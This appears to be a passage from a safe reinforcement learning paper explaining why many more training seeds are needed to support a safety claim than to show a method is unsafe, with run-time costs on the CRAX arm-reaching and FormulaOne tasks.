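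A few seeds can be enough to show that a method is unsafe. If half of all trained policies break the limit by a wide margin, there is an 88% chance that at least one of three runs will do so. Supporting a claim of safety takes far more seeds, because ruling out a failure rate of 10% with 95% confidence requires 29 runs without a failure. For one method, those runs take a little over six hours on CRAX's arm-reaching task, at 13 minutes each, and 23 days on FormulaOne, at 19 hours each on one graphics processor.
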